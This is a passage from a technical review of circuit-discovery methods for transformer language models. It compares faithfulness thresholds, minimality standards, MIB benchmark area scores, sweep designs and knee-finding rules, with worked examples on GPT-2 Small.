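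The 0.9 cutoff matches the circuits' faithfulness only loosely, because a circuit with f = 0.99 and one with f = 0.94 both pass. On pronouns, the policy's circuit is nearly six times as large as ACDC's but has only a sixth of the error, and some of its extra edges may account for that. The best evidence that ACDC's search is better comes from simple syllogisms, multiple choice and docstrings, where its circuits are both smaller and more faithful. ACDC was also run with only three thresholds, so its circuits tend to overshoot the 0.9 cutoff, and a finer sweep would probably shrink some of them further.

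Khadka overstates the country–capital result in concluding that even a search over single edges can't capture some behaviours faithfully within this graph. The whole graph has f = 1, and a KL-based version of the attribution ranking reached 0.92 with 3,000 edges, so faithful circuits exist. ACDC tests one edge at a time. If a behaviour is spread thinly over thousands of edges, removing any one of them can have an effect below 0.001, while removing them all loses most of the faithfulness. A lower threshold would probably have reached 0.9 with a much larger circuit.

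Tasks with equal f can also have different errors. At f = 0.9, the divergence may be 0.3 for a task with a KL_cut of 3 but only 0.05 for a task with a KL_cut of 0.5. Dividing by KL_cut makes the scores comparable as fractions, but a researcher who cares about the absolute change in the output should fix the KL itself.

### What "smallest" can mean

Every size in the table is the smallest that a search found, and a much smaller circuit may exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards of minimality, each of which assumes a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as "the KL is at most 0.15".

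They illustrate the standards with a toy network of six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network outputs the XOR of the six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 both output x₁, components 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for every input.

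| Standard | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | 1 |

The obvious algorithm goes through the components once and deletes each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. In this network it deletes only component 6, whatever the order, because removing any other component alone breaks the cancellation. Repeating the pass deletes nothing more. The search therefore returns five components, each individually necessary within that circuit, although a single component would be enough.

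The algorithms also differ greatly in how many faithfulness tests they need. One greedy pass tests each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges once. Repeating passes until no single edge can be deleted without breaking the circuit guarantees local minimality, but could take up to 528 million tests. Binary search puts the edges in a fixed order and tries to delete the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it tries to delete more, and otherwise less. This takes only 15 tests, but guarantees only that deleting the next edge in the order would break the circuit.

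Step 4 of Gao and colleagues' method is a binary search of this sort, presumably over nodes ordered by their trained numbers. The search alone can guarantee at most quasi-minimality, so it is not surprising that they had to remove idle nodes by hand. Finding a small circuit depends mostly on the training that produces the order.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary tests aren't monotonic, since some edges work against the model's usual answer and adding one back can raise the KL. Hadad and colleagues construct a monotonic test by requiring the circuit to stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region and for every replacement activation from a region at least as large. Adding a component to the circuit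 swaps its replacement activation for its real one. If the test allows every mixture of activations from that region, it has already covered the real activation as a possible replacement, so adding the component can't make a passing circuit fail.

This guarantee is slow to compute. On a digit classifier with 31 neurons, certifying closeness over the input region alone took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for testing sample inputs. The largest network tested had 72 units. A subset-minimal circuit also isn't necessarily the smallest, as components 2 and 4 show.

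The smallest faithful circuit can be found using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Using only blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower bound on its size, which the greedy circuits for the digit classifier sometimes matched. Checking groups of up to three edges in GPT-2 Small would involve up to 5.7 trillion groups.

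Researchers working on language models therefore report upper bounds on the minimum circuit size, and how loose a bound is depends on the search. Some of the 16-fold gap between sparse and dense models could arise because masks are easier to train well on sparse models, even though Gao and colleagues tuned the pruning separately for each. A lower bound for the dense model would settle this, but nobody can compute one at that scale.

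### How much depends on the threshold

Nothing about the tasks requires a value of 0.15 or 0.9. On a choice between two answers, a loss of 0.10 means a probability of about 90% on the right one and 0.20 means 82%, and either limit would be just as defensible. Draye and colleagues have a better basis for their limit, which is the original model's loss plus a small allowance. The size of the allowance is still partly a matter of convenience, because a tighter limit slows training.

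A shared threshold can also be unreachable for some tasks and trivial for others. Khadka therefore trained the policy with a separate target for each task, slightly below the best score that its 3,000 candidate edges could reach, and used 0.9 only for the final comparison. Separate targets make training easier, but they no longer hold circuits to equal quality across tasks, which was the reason for fixing the faithfulness.

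The effect of the threshold on minimal circuit size varies a lot. When Hadad and colleagues varied the allowed gap in the correct answer's logit on their 31-neuron network, circuits found with sample inputs averaged 19.7 neurons at a gap of 0.5, 12.6 at 2 and 9.4 at 3. On an eight-filter network that steers a taxiing aircraft, raising the limit from 0.92 to 1.00 cut the average only from 5.8 filters to 5.6. These networks are tiny, and averaging over about a hundred circuits smooths out the jumps in any one of them.

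The size of the smallest circuit can be very sensitive to the faithfulness limit. Among the three invented circuits, the smallest within a limit of 0.80 has 20 edges, while the smallest within 0.79 has 40. The copy operation that Mondorf and colleagues studied is much less sensitive over part of its range, where an error 46 times as large made the circuit only a third smaller.

A multiplier λ on the error shows how sensitive circuit size is to the KL limit. If λ has settled and size varies smoothly with the limit, λ is the number of edges removed per unit of extra KL allowed. At λ = 500, loosening the limit by 0.01 removes about five edges, which hardly matters in a circuit of 400. At λ = 20,000 it removes about 200, and the reported size reflects the choice of limit more than the model.

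Comparisons between methods can be more sensitive to the choice of f than the sizes are. Raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the allowed divergence. At 0.95, none of the ten ACDC circuits in Khadka's table would pass, but four of the policy's would (pronouns, Greater-Than, acronyms and indirect objects). ACDC could probably reach 0.95 at a lower threshold, but its circuits would grow, and the table doesn't show whether they would still be smaller than the policy's.

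## Sweeping the target and reporting the whole curve

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by finding and scoring circuits at many sizes. This is useful mainly because which method wins can depend on the threshold. Suppose two methods, X and Y, find the following circuits for one task, where faithfulness f is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

| Edges kept | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
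|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, method X | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| f, method Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Y wins easily with a budget of 1%, but X wins with a budget of 20%. If the researcher instead requires f to be at least 0.8, Y wins because it needs a tenth as many edges as X. If the requirement is 0.9, X wins because Y reaches 0.9 only with the whole model. All four experiments are reasonable, but a reader who saw only one of them couldn't tell that the two curves cross.

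When the curves don't cross, a sweep supports a stronger claim than any single comparison. For example, uniform gradient sampling beat ACDC at every circuit size on Greater-Than, so choosing a different budget would not have reversed the result.

### Two areas under the curve

MIB, the interpretability benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, reduces a sweep to two numbers. It measures f at nine sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. Writing f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k, the two scores are

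CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

The benchmark approximates each area by a sum over strips. Each strip's width is the difference between two neighbouring sizes, and its height is the average of the values at its two edges. The sums for method X are as follows.

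| Strip | Width | Mean f | Added to CPR | Mean distance from 1 | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.330 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.550 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| Total | | | 1.015 | | 0.135 |

The circuit with half the edges has f = 1.2, which raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of 1, so a CPR well above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

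No single curve can have a CPR well above 1 and a low CMD, because CMD is always at least |1 − CPR|. Yet the benchmark lists a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for EAP-IG on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG refines edge attribution patching by averaging gradients over several mixtures of the original and altered prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) that the benchmark ranks edges differently for the two scores. For CPR it uses the signed attribution score, so edges that work against the right answer come last. For CMD it uses the absolute value, so strong edges of either sign come first. A method's two scores therefore usually describe two different series of circuits.

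### Which sizes the scores count

The area under the faithfulness curve depends on whether the size axis is linear or logarithmic. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* defines CPR as this area "with respect to circuit size", which suggests a linear axis, and the scores of random circuits confirm it. A random selection of edges is nearly useless until it includes almost all of them, so f stays near 0 up to half the edges and reaches 1 for the whole model. Only the last strip of the curve, from half the edges to all of them, contributes to the area. On a linear axis, it adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to CPR. On a logarithmic axis running from 0.1% to 100%, the strip is a tenth of the total width and would add only 0.05. Published CPR scores for random rankings run from 0.25 to 0.32.

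On a linear axis, sizes from 10% to 100% of the edges cover 90% of the width, and sizes below 1% cover 1%. The next table gives each size's weight in the sum and the weight it would have on a logarithmic axis.

| Sizes | Edges in GPT-2 Small | Weight, linear axis | Weight, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% | 32 to 325 | 1.4% | 38% |
| 2%, 5% | 650 to 1,625 | 6% | 23% |
| 10% | 3,249 | 7.5% | 10% |
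| 20%, 50% | 6,498 to 16,246 | 60% | 23% |
| Whole model | 32,491 | 25% | 5% |

People don't read circuits as large as 6,498 or 16,246 edges, but these two sizes account for 60% of the weight in the benchmark. ACDC's pronoun circuit has about 0.2% of its model's edges, and the CodeLlama-13B circuits are smaller than the smallest size in the benchmark.

The choice of axis can change which method scores better. Method Y recovers 80% of the model's logit difference with 1% of the edges, where X recovers 20%. Y's CPR is 0.842 and its CMD is 0.148, both worse than X's. But if CMD is computed over the same five points on a logarithmic axis, and divided by the axis width to keep the same scale, it is 0.300 for X and 0.185 for Y, so Y scores better.

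A method that fails completely at the four smallest sizes scores only about 0.014 worse on CPR or CMD than one that matches the model at those sizes. This difference is negligible on CPR, where the leading methods differ by tenths, but it matters more on CMD, where they often differ by 0.01 or 0.02.

Other software leaves the choice of axis to the user. In the code library auto_circuit, the function *Area under curve* has a setting that replaces each size by its base-10 logarithm. But a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so it needs an arbitrary smallest size. Extending the axis from 0.1% down to 0.01%, which is three edges in GPT-2 Small, would give the circuits in that range as much weight as all those from 10% to 100%. The safest practice is to publish the curve itself, so that readers can compute the area on either axis.

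### Trained masks on the benchmark

A trained mask can be evaluated this way by ranking the edges by their mask values. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR scores for two entries that use trained masks, alongside methods that use only ablations or gradients. Qwen-2.5 here is the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

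| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (trained mask) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Ablating each edge separately | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Ensemble that includes Edge Pruning | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM is Edin and colleagues' own method. When two positions in a prompt carry similar information, a head can shift its attention from one to the other, so ablating either attention score alone has little effect and ordinary gradients understate the importance of both. GIM changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of perturbing both scores together.

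The gap between 0.97 and 1.85 in this table is poor evidence that trained masks are less faithful. Uniform gradient sampling trains its mask to reproduce the model's output, and perfect reproduction at every size gives a CPR of 1, so its scores of 0.97 and 0.98 are about what a good method of this kind should get. Its mask values also have no sign. An edge that strongly opposes the right answer gets a high value because leaving it out would change the output, whereas a signed ranking puts that edge last and scores well above 1.

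The shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025 opened the benchmark to outside teams. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. They could upload either nine circuits, one for each size, or an importance score for every edge, which the organisers used to build a circuit of each size. The organisers scored the entries on private prompts containing names and objects that the public data didn't include.

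Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the other *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, started Edge Pruning from attribution scores, much like Gu and colleagues' hybrid. They ranked the EAP-IG scores within each layer, converted the ranks into starting values of log α, and trained for 1,000 steps. They then restored each edge's sign, using either its original attribution score or the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to its mask. Their best entry averaged the resulting ranking with three attribution rankings. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD, on the private prompts.

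| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Average of four rankings | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

Mask training raised the average CPR by 0.16, with nearly all of the gain from GPT-2, and made CMD slightly worse in all three columns. One would expect the opposite from a method that trains on KL divergence.

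Two features of the set-up probably explain it. Mondorf and colleagues chose their settings to minimise CMD − CPR, and since CPR varies by tenths and CMD by hundredths, the search mostly selected for high CPR. They also trained each mask at one target and scored it at every size. For indirect objects the target was 97.5% sparsity, or 812 edges in GPT-2 Small. Excluding the whole model, which is the same for every method, about 95% of the weight falls on circuits larger than that. To build those, the evaluation adds back edges that training closed, in order of their scores. A closed gate gets almost no gradient, so that order probably depends more on the starting values than on training.

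Small differences in these tables mean little. The multiple-choice test has only 50 private and 50 public prompts, and the CPR of the warm-started Edge Pruning entry was 1.16 on one set and 0.99 on the other. Implementation matters even more. Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 2.49 for EAP-IG with the standard selection of edges on GPT-2's public test, where the benchmark lists 1.85. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the baselines exactly. The organisers' tables in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* seem to mix test sets, because the EAP-IG scores match the public figures while the entries beside them have private ones. On multiple choice, the ensemble's CMD is 0.04 and the baseline's private score is 0.05, but the table lists the baseline at 0.08, which makes the ensemble's CMD look half as large.

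### Retraining or re-thresholding

Researchers use "sweep" for two procedures. In a retraining sweep, they train a new mask for each target or penalty weight, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they varied Edge Pruning's final target. In a re-thresholding sweep, they take one trained mask or one ranking and cut it at many thresholds, as the benchmark does with uploaded scores.

Re-thresholding always gives nested circuits, meaning that each circuit contains all the smaller ones, because the top 100 edges of a ranking are also among its top 400. Retraining may not give nested circuits, because each run is a separate optimization and the best small circuit need not lie inside the best larger one.

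For example, a model might have five useful edges. One direct edge gives a rough answer and lowers KL from 1.2 to 0.6. The other four form a chain that lowers KL to 0.1 by itself but does nothing if any edge is missing. All five together lower KL to 0.05.

| Edges kept | Ranking with the direct edge first | Ranking with the chain first | Best circuit of each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
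| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best one-edge circuit is the direct edge, and the best four-edge circuit is the chain without that edge. No single ranking of edges can produce both, so any nested series of circuits is suboptimal at some size. Retraining the mask for each size could produce both, provided that training finds the chain.

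The benefit depends on how often real models behave like this. The masks on Gemma 9B's latents were nearly always nested even though each was trained separately, which suggests that re-thresholding would have lost little there. When retrained circuits are not nested, the cause may be the random seed rather than the target size. Edge Pruning's circuits vary with the seed, so a 200-edge circuit and a 400-edge circuit trained with different seeds would differ somewhat even if size had no effect. Separating the effects of seed and size requires several seeds per target.

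A direct test would train Edge Pruning once for each of the nine sizes, cut one of those masks at the same sizes, and compare the curves. The shared task accepted both kinds of entry but didn't pair them this way for a trained mask. Nikankin and colleagues came closest, but they used attribution scores instead of a trained mask. Their baseline is a greedy algorithm that builds a circuit backwards from the output by adding the highest-ranked edges that connect to it. They replaced it with an integer program, which is solved separately for each size to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. A smaller circuit found this way need not be contained in a larger one. For example, if one path through the model has two edges and a total score of 6, and a separate path has three edges and a score of 10, the program picks the first path at a budget of two edges and only the second at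 a budget of three.

On the validation prompts, the integer program had a better CMD than the greedy method in three of six combinations of model and task, and a better CPR in only two. It was much better at maximising total scores, but this barely improved faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores. Their result suggests that choosing edges afresh at each size gains little when the scores stay fixed. It is weaker evidence about masks, because retraining also re-estimates each edge's value alongside the others, and a fixed score cannot capture a chain like the one in the table.

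The benchmark's rules also treat the two kinds of entry unequally. Each size is an upper limit, so a team that uploads nine separate circuits could presumably reuse its best 2% circuit at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. A team that submits a ranking can't do this, because the organisers take the top edges up to the limit, including any that make the circuit less faithful.

### The cost of a sweep

Re-thresholding needs one training run and an evaluation at each size. Retraining multiplies the training time by the number of targets times the number of seeds. The table uses the run times for Edge Pruning from the section on schedules.

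| Model | One run (GPU-hours) | Ten targets | Ten targets, three seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 1,120 | 11,200 | 33,600 |

A sweep on GPT-2 Small runs overnight on one GPU. On CodeLlama-13B, ten runs one after another would take 32 GPUs 350 hours, or about two weeks, for a single task and a single kind of prompt.

These figures leave out tuning. For each pair of model and task, Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten settings with 17,496 possible combinations, though Bayesian optimisation tries only a small part of such a space. The target sparsity was one of the ten settings, so the best values for the others may depend on it. A retraining sweep that uses the same learning rates at every size could make the curve look worse at sizes those rates don't suit.

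Starting from attribution scores saves time. At the speed of Gu and colleagues' hybrid, ten runs on GPT-2 Small would take about 4.4 hours instead of 7.5. Storing the mask at intermediate steps of one Edge Pruning run would also save time, since the rising target passes through every size. But a linear schedule spends few steps on the smallest circuits, which are the ones people want to read, so their stored masks would be the least reliable. It seems more sensible to re-threshold one mask over the full range and then retrain at three or four sizes of interest. If the retrained circuits have much the same KL as the re-thresholded ones, the re-thresholded curve is probably good enough.

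### One circuit to read

A curve describes many circuits, but someone who wants to know how the model does the task has to pick one. Even in Gao and colleagues' sparse models, each circuit took about a day to read. Reading all nine of the benchmark's circuits for one task would waste effort even if the larger ones were readable. Most other uses, such as checking whether two tasks share a mechanism or predicting the effect of removing a particular head, also need a definite set of edges.

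The area scores don't help to pick a single circuit. X has the better CPR and CMD, but a researcher who can read at most 325 edges of GPT-2 Small, about 1% of the total, should take the circuit from Y, because faithfulness at that size matters more to them than any score the benchmark reports. A budget of 1% would have targeted that size from the start.

A researcher who runs a sweep still has to choose a threshold, but can do so after seeing how faithfulness changes with circuit size. This makes it easy to pick the size at which a favoured method or explanation looks best. Writing down a rule beforehand, such as choosing the smallest circuit with a KL below 0.15, prevents most of that, especially if the researcher uses one set of prompts to choose the circuit and another to report its faithfulness.

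Nested circuits make it easier to change the circuit size later. Someone who has understood a 65-edge circuit and finds it too unfaithful can move to the 162-edge one and study only the 97 new edges, although these may change what the first 65 appear to do. A larger retrained circuit may use a different route through the model, so the earlier work may not carry over. This is a reason to prefer re-thresholding for circuits that people will read, even where retraining gives a slightly better curve.

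## Where the curve bends

People who need one circuit from a trade-off curve often pick the knee, the smallest size before KL starts to climb steeply. That makes sense if the curve has a knee and if the knee's position depends on the model rather than on how the curve was measured and plotted. Published results only partly support either condition.

### Measured curves on GPT-2 Small

The best-known curves are from 2024, when Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching. They plotted KL divergence against sparsity for pronouns, Greater-Than and two versions of indirect object identification, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. On pronouns and the single-template version, Edge Pruning does about as well as the other methods at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. On Greater-Than and the 30-template version, it does much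 better, especially at high sparsity.

With 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit at 98.8% sparsity (about 390 edges) is as faithful as an ACDC circuit at 96.8% (about 1,040). At higher sparsities, ACDC's KL exceeds 0.69, the value for a circuit that gives the two names equal probability. A circuit with a higher KL does worse than an even split, for instance because it strongly favors the wrong name.

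It isn't clear how good the two matched circuits are. In a separate test with 200 training examples, ACDC already had a KL of 0.92 at 96.6% sparsity. If the sweep gave similar values, both matched circuits do worse than a coin flip, although Bhaskar and colleagues say Edge Pruning does better than that.

Few papers give the points on their curves as numbers. The next table collects some printed values for Edge Pruning, half of them from Haider and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline.

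| Task | Sparsity | Edges (approx.) | KL | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 94.8% | 1,690 | 0.169 | Haider and colleagues |
| Indirect object | 96.6% | 1,105 | 0.25 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Pronouns | 98.9% | 357 | 0.070 | Haider and colleagues |
| Pronouns | 99.79% | 68 | 0.492 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Greater-Than | 98.8% | 390 | 0.044 | Haider and colleagues |
| Greater-Than | 99.77% | 75 | 0.399 | Bhaskar and colleagues |

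The 68-edge pronoun circuit clearly fails. Its top prediction is the right pronoun on only 55% of prompts, and it agrees with the full model on 64%.

These numbers don't require a knee between the two pronoun circuits. The smaller circuit has about a fifth as many edges as the larger one and 7 times the KL. A similar reduction on Greater-Than comes with 9 times the KL, and on indirect objects, reducing the edges by a factor of 1.5 comes with 1.5 times the KL. The results would look much the same if KL were proportional to 1/size, or slightly steeper, and a curve like that has no knee. Two points per task aren't enough to tell whether there is one, particularly when they come from different groups whose prompts may differ.

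Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) report where accuracy bends in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. Their method, DiscoGP, trains masks on GPT-2 Small's weights and edges together and replaces whatever it removes with zeros. On indirect object identification, accuracy stays nearly perfect until about 1% of the edges (about 325) or 15% of the nodes are left, and then drops. However, accuracy can stay flat while KL is already rising.

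### Sweeps over heads

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, swept attention heads and edges separately in GPT-2 Small. They mix noise into the activations, so that a head with output h passes on

w·h + (1 − w)·noise

where the noise has the same mean and variance as that head's outputs over the batch. Training adjusts all the weights w together to keep KL low, with an extra term that penalises the information getting through. The circuit is then the k heads with the largest w.

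An ablation replaced the method's information term with the expected L₀ penalty from subnetwork probing. On Greater-Than, this version performed comparably to the original only in circuits with fewer than about 20 of the 144 heads, and was much worse at every larger size. One possible reason is that the order of firmly closed gates gives little information about which head to add back next.

Bian and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates in place of the noise. These seem to do better only below about 45 heads. The wording of that result is muddled, but their argument makes sense only on this reading. They discount this range because every method has a high KL there, so in effect they place the end of the usable curve at around a third of the heads.

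The sweep matters here because the ranking of methods changes several times as circuits grow. On Greater-Than, IBCircuit does worse than ACDC in small circuits and matches it at about 70 heads. On the indirect-object task, IBCircuit has the better logit difference in small circuits but falls behind above 90 heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that IBCircuit struggles at extreme sparsity on Greater-Than because the task has many right answers instead of one.

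With edges instead of heads, IBCircuit beats ACDC and edge attribution patching on both tasks, and its KL on Greater-Than stays below 0.15 even for very sparse circuits. But these points come from runs with different weights on the information term, ranging from 0.01 to 1, with larger weights for smaller circuits. In GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges, the reported advantage over edge attribution patching is for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. The smallest of these is almost as large as the whole graph of GPT-2 Small, so the result doesn't show the shape of the curve for circuits small enough for a person to read.

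### Finding the knee with a rule

Picking a knee by eye can lead to wishful thinking, so it is better to use a rule. A common rule is to choose the point on the curve furthest from the straight line joining its two ends.

1. Rescale the circuit sizes so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Call the result x.
2. Rescale KL in the same way and call it y. The curve now runs from (0, 1) down to (1, 0).
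3. For each circuit, compute 1 − x − y, which grows with its distance below the straight line.
4. Take the circuit with the largest value as the knee.

Accuracy rises with size, so the distance for accuracy is y − x. The table applies the rule to ten invented circuits, each twice the size of the one before. The "log" columns replace each size with its logarithm before step 1.

| Edges | KL | Distance, linear | Distance, log | Accuracy | Distance, linear | Distance, log |
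|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 55% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 80% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 95% | 0.90 | **0.58** |
| 512 | 0.30 | 0.73 | **0.32** | 98% | **0.94** | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 2,048 | 0.11 | **0.80** | 0.26 | 99% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.22 |
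| 8,192 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 16,384 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

For the same ten circuits, the knee in KL is at 2,048 edges when the edge-count axis is linear and at 512 when it is logarithmic. The knee in accuracy is at 512 or 256. On the linear axis, the five smallest circuits fall in the leftmost 3% of the plot, so the steep part of the curve looks almost vertical and the knee appears to the right of it.

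Accuracy bends at smaller sizes because it changes only when the circuit's top answer changes. As the circuit shrinks from 2,048 to 256 edges, KL rises from 0.11 to 0.50 while accuracy falls by four points. The circuit gives the answer less probability but still usually ranks it first. Logit difference and accuracy diverge in a similar way for Bhaskar and colleagues' 68-edge pronoun circuit. Its logit difference averages 0.97 in favor of the right pronoun, which makes that pronoun about 2.6 times as likely as the wrong one, but the circuit gets barely half the prompts right.

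The position of the knee depends as much on the range of the sweep as on the axis. If the smallest circuit has 256 edges instead of 32, the knee for KL on the logarithmic axis moves from 512 to 2,048. If the largest circuit has 2,048 edges instead of 16,384, the knee on the linear axis moves from 2,048 to 512.

The rule also finds a knee when there isn't one. Suppose KL = c/n for a circuit of n edges, so that every doubling of the circuit halves the KL, and suppose the sweep runs from a edges to b edges. The distance is largest where the curve is parallel to the straight line. The curve's slope is −c/n² and the line's slope is −c/(ab), so the rule always returns

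n = √(ab)

This is about 724 edges for a sweep from 32 to 16,384 edges, and 256 for a sweep from 32 to 2,048. It depends only on where the researcher started and stopped the sweep.

A better test is to plot KL against size on logarithmic axes, where c/n is a straight line and a real knee appears as a change of slope. In the invented data, each doubling from 128 edges upwards multiplies KL by between 0.5 and 0.7, with no clear break. The slope changes only below 128 edges, where the circuit already has little faithfulness.

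### Bends that training makes

Even a clear change of slope may be an artifact of the search. A sweep over fixed penalty weights can skip a range of sizes, as in the example of the three invented circuits, and the gap then looks like a sharp drop in the curve. Training to a target size inside the gap shows whether good circuits exist there.

The curve can also bend because pruning stalls. A sweep with the first version of Edge Pruning, which had no node masks, would have ended at low sparsity. A reader might have mistaken its last point for the smallest circuit that works, even though the limit came from the pruning method rather than GPT-2.

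Rounding half-open gates can also bend the curve, since one wrongly closed gate matters more in a circuit of 70 edges than in one of 7,000. If the curve bends when every mask is scored after rounding but not before, rounding is the cause.

A weak search makes the curve bend too early as edges are removed. ACDC needs over two and a half times as many edges as Edge Pruning for the same KL, so its bend reflects ACDC more than GPT-2. The same may be true of Edge Pruning's bend. The edge count at a measured knee, like a measured minimum size, is therefore only an upper limit.

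Training can also make a curve look too flat. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applied DiscoGP to two speech encoders, networks that turn audio into vectors for use in other tasks. As a control, it also trained masks on a network with random weights. On a task with 15 vowels, where guessing gives about 7%, the random network's circuit scored 77%, compared with 89% for the circuit from the trained encoder HuBERT.

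The random network had learned nothing about vowels, so most of that ability must have come from the choice of which weights and edges to keep. A curve of accuracy against circuit size could stay high for the same reason. These masks cover individual weights, which gives them far more freedom than masks on edges alone, so the effect is probably smaller in most circuit work. Running the same sweep on a random network would show how large it is.

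### Seeds and held-out prompts

Repeating each run with several random seeds shows which bends are due to chance. Bhaskar and colleagues trained 12 masks per task, with target sparsities of 97.5% for indirect objects, 99.0% for Greater-Than and 97.0% for pronouns. Sparsity and KL barely varied, although any two circuits for a task typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. The height of the curve at those sizes is therefore reproducible even though the edges differ. But they didn't repeat the test near 99.8%, where the pronoun and Greater-Than circuits fail and a knee would be.

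A rule of thumb is to compare the spread between seeds with the change between neighbouring circuit sizes. If KL varies by 0.1 across seeds and rises by 0.08 from one size to the next, the rise is not evidence of a bend.

Failures such as a stall or a gap between penalties would repeat with every seed, so the researcher has to change the training itself to catch them, for example by running it longer or starting the small circuit from a larger one that works. It is also easy to check whether the measured KL rises with circuit size on the training prompts. With a limit of "at most k edges", the best possible KL can't get worse as k grows, because the smaller circuit is still allowed, so a rise means the search missed a better circuit.

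Testing circuits on held-out prompts reveals overfitting. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on only 150 to 200 prompts for most tasks, far fewer than the number of candidate edges. They scored the circuits on separate test sets of up to 36,084 prompts, whereas earlier work had usually scored circuits on the prompts used to find them. If the curve bends on the test prompts but not on the training prompts, the mask has kept edges that help only on the training prompts.

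The amount of data also shifts the curve. The next table extends the comparison on indirect objects at 96.6% sparsity to larger training sets.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run (too slow) |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |

If KL is roughly proportional to 1/size in this region, Edge Pruning's improvement from 0.25 to 0.20 with more data is equivalent to adding about 25% more edges. The run took only slightly longer, 3,042 seconds instead of 2,756, because the number of training steps was fixed. Edge attribution patching got slightly worse with more data, which suggests that its approximation is the problem.

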